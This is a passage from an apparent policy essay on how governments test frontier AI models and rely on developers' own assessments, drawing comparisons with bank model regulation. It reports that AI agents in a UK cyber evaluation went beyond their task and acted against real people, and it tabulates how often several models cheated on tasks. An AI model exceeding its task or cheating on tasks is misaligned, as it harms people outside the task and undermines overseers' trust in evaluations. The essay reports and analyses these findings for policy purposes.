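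Two former officials said that CAISI officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the agency's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the agency more money.

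Some of the pressure to strengthen CAISSI comes from the industry. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A developer may reasonably prefer a competent government tester to an incompetent one, or to fifty states with their own rules, so its support for the centre need not mean that it would welcome having its own model rejected.

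### Who lets the testers in

A bank that refused to show the ECB a model could not expect to keep using it to calculate its capital requirement, but the UK AI Security Institute has no such leverage over AI developers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies".

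Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. In October the administration reportedly reversed its request, which The Straits Times interpreted as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. But the British institute had learned that a request from a foreign government could cut off its access to the most important models.

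The institute's testing capacity can also fail. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had named these tests as the fallback standard, a regulator would have had no fallback during the pause. A second approved tester would reduce that risk.

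American officials have more influence over releases than CAISI's budget suggests. Executive Order 14409 created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This limit is about as long as the four-week test that made overruling a developer practical in the earlier example.

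However, this process covers only cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, both sets the standard and decides which models it covers, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. Tucker (2026) notes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's arrangements with developers remain confidential.

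Two people told CNBC that the administration also decides which organisations may use the companies' most advanced models (reported in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House calls participation voluntary. Developers have evidently been willing to accept restrictions that no statute imposes.

In the euro area, the ECB had both the staff to inspect 65 banks' models and the authority to restrict them. Britain has specialist AI testers, but they depend on developers' consent. The United States has the authority, at least informally, but gives its civilian testers little money. If testers find a fault, officials need authority to stop the developer from releasing the model anyway. They can block a model without testers, but will have trouble explaining why the developer is wrong.

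### Evidence that stays inside the companies

Outsiders can test a model's answers, but only developers see how they use it internally. This matters most for automated AI research, in which models help build their successors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that such automation could make progress too fast for anyone to measure capabilities and assess risks.

In late November the institute briefed the British prime minister on this danger in a letter. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German-language blog, the letter draws on the institute's tests and also on the companies' internal data. Among the figures it attributes to developers are these:

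- Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs almost six working days of AI labour per day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

The British government has no independent way to produce these figures, though they may well be accurate. A future law could also base requirements on them, as bank regulation does with banks' own estimates. If a developer had to add safeguards once AI led 30% of its research, it would have a reason to count more projects as led by humans. METR has estimated that models now improve about twice as fast as before, but ai-monitor reports that METR also worked from internal data.

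Governments also rely on tests built by AI companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test built by Scale, a private AI company, that government agencies can use to judge a model's risk in chemistry. A shared test is better than each developer choosing its own, and CAISSI could not easily build many with $10 million a year. But if Scale's test omits a danger, every agency that uses it will miss that danger, just as bank supervisors could approve a flawed model because it resembled all the others.

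### Outside testers and the OpenAI dismissals

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors whom the developers choose. That is too strong. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, called *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports its own tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, it found these rates:

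| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan could observe the models' behaviour directly, which the Basel Committee could not do when it compared banks' estimates in 2013. The gap between the two Google models also suggests that a good result for one of a company's models is a poor guide to its others.

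The tracker covers models already on sale, and a startup cannot test a model that a developer keeps to itself. Cheating on a task is also far from causing a disaster. Testers may hesitate to publish embarrassing results about companies that could hire them, although at least one, Gray Swan, has been willing to.

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation, and often its staff's, to test unreleased models. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI maintains that the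 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could expose its security weaknesses or help someone steal a model. But the dispute matters for independent testing even if OpenAI's account is correct. METR is a private organisation with no legal right to OpenAI's information, and OpenAI sets the terms on which its employees may talk to METR. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, outside evaluators will hear less from the employees who know best where to look for problems.

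Dependence on firms therefore carries over to AI and is stronger than in banking. If a law gave developers' assessments formal standing, this dependence would probably do more to entrench them than any of the other mechanisms. Governments could address two of its causes, limited funding and testers' lack of a right of access. Tripling CAISI's budget would cost $20 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the revenue of the companies it tests. A statute could give testers a right of access, as the bills to place government evaluators inside companies would. The shortage of outcomes to check assessments against will last much longer, and regulators can only decide who should bear that uncertainty.

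### Developers as national assets

Governments have a stronger motive to favour AI developers than to favour banks, because they see AI as a source of military as well as economic strength. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It closes a route by which Chinese developers could use American chips without importing them.

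This favour costs American chipmakers and cloud companies some of their sales, because the United States is protecting its lead in AI rather than the profits of every technology company. That lead could also make strict safety rules easier to bear. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. An American regulator could then hold back a model for a few weeks with less fear that a Chinese rival would overtake it, though officials might not use the extra time that way.

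The administration treats finished models as national property too. Before it asked developers to keep new models from British testers, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites. It has been gentler at home, where Trump in September asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

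Europe is supporting AI development with computing power. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November that Europe plans seven very large computing centres for about €30 billion and needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

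These plans give the EU little reason to be lenient with the largest developers, most of which are American or Chinese. Its rules for the most capable models mainly restrain foreign companies, much as a high output floor would have restrained European banks more than American ones. The EU would have more reason to be lenient if the new computing centres helped a European company become a leading developer.

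### Action against the same companies

On 24 September, Politico reported the White House's request about British testing. The next day, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The White House was treating the company's models as too valuable to share with an ally while the Pentagon was treating the company as a danger.

The dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. An appeals court panel upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different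 law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and says it has also demanded it from people at other AI companies.

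The FTC can compel developers to hand over safety records that CAISI can only request. But the FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is the easier of the two to allege when a company hid an incident, but a deception case would be weak if the company truthfully described a dangerous model and released it anyway.

### Whether hostility makes a permission easier to withdraw

A government's hostility toward a developer weakens entrenchment in one narrow sense, because the government risks less politically by acting against a developer it dislikes. If Anthropic held a right to have its own assessments accepted, officials who already regard it as a security risk would be unlikely to defend that right.

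It is much less useful for making assessments more accurate. A developer has a reason to correct a faulty assessment only if doing so makes withdrawal less likely:

Benefit of repair = (chance of withdrawal if faulty − chance if sound) × cost of withdrawal

Suppose, as in the earlier game, that withdrawal costs the developer 10 and repair costs 2. The probabilities are invented:

| Government's attitude | Chance of withdrawal if faulty | Chance if sound | Benefit of repair | Developer's choice |
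|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 5% | 0% | 0.5 | Leave the fault |
| Hostile | 60% | 50% | 1.0 | Leave the fault |
| Impartial | 60% | 5% | 5.5 | Repair |

When an assessment is faulty, the hostile government withdraws permissions twelve times as often as the protective one. The developer still doesn't fix the fault, because it expects trouble with the government whatever its tests find. Spending on lawyers or on better relations with the president may help it more than spending on evaluations.

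The Pentagon case fits this pattern closely. The conflict started over limits Anthropic wanted to place on how its models were used, and the company's control over those models counted against it in court. Neither ruling depended on whether the company's evaluations were accurate.

Hostility can also make it harder for a government to withdraw a permission for genuine safety reasons. After the Californian ruling, a developer that lost a safety permission could argue that the safety concern was a pretext, and a judge would have more reason to take that argument seriously. Developers will also ask for stronger legal protection in advance, as Hashim believes Anthropic did in its draft bill. Such protection outlasts the officials who provoked it, so a quarrel with one administration could restrict a more impartial successor.

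The American evidence comes from one unusual administration and mostly from one company. It supports only the limited conclusion that national-champion politics would protect the industry's right to self-assessment more than it would protect any single developer. The government can punish Anthropic without slowing American AI much, because customers can turn to OpenAI or Google. Ending self-assessment across the industry could slow American AI as a whole, and officials who worry about China would resist that. The euro area reached a similar result when the ECB took over decisions on individual banks' models, which left the industry's right to use its own models better protected than any single bank.

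### An industry without a Basel Committee

No international body writes common rules for AI developers' assessments as the Basel Committee does for banks, so countries have no agreed minimum. Each can attract developers by being lenient, as in the two-country model of bank rules, and none can cite a shared standard when its own industry asks for relief. Critics of American AI policy also lack an international standard to judge it against, whereas Dutch officials could compare the recent American changes to bank capital rules with the Basel standard.

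AI also has no equivalent of the Basel Committee, so any country can change its AI rules without waiting for others to agree. Basel II spread banks' internal models to many countries at once, and the Committee then needed its members' consensus to limit them. If each of 28 members had a 95% chance of accepting a reform, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only 24% of the time. A joint agreement on frontier AI might need only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, but they trust each other far less than the Committee's members do. If two rivals each had a 50% chance of accepting a deal, and also decided independently, both would accept it 25% of the time, about as often as the 28 members would all accept a reform.

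In one respect, a state that adopts strict rules alone also risks less in AI than in banking. A bank's capital rules depend on its home country, so strict rules can handicap a country's own banks when they compete abroad. The EU's rules for AI models apply to any company that sells there, so strict rules burden foreign and European developers alike within the EU market. However, developers can avoid these rules for models they use only internally by running them in a more lenient country.

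Britain is now trying to create common rules. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants an agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. The compact would rest on four principles, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

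A country without its own testers could then rely on British results instead of a developer's. An unfavourable British result might also put pressure on an American developer with customers abroad, as foreign distrust did on Boeing. British testers would need access to the model, which Washington was able to interrupt in September.

The order in which participants join the negotiations may matter as much as the principles, as smaller banks found in the Basel II talks. The AI Security Institute plans to develop good practice with the leading developers first and use it to inform formal standards later. This is sensible because the developers know the most about their models. But if the resulting standards specify how developers should measure their own risk before anyone has decided whether developers should do the measuring, other countries may copy the self-assessment along with the method.
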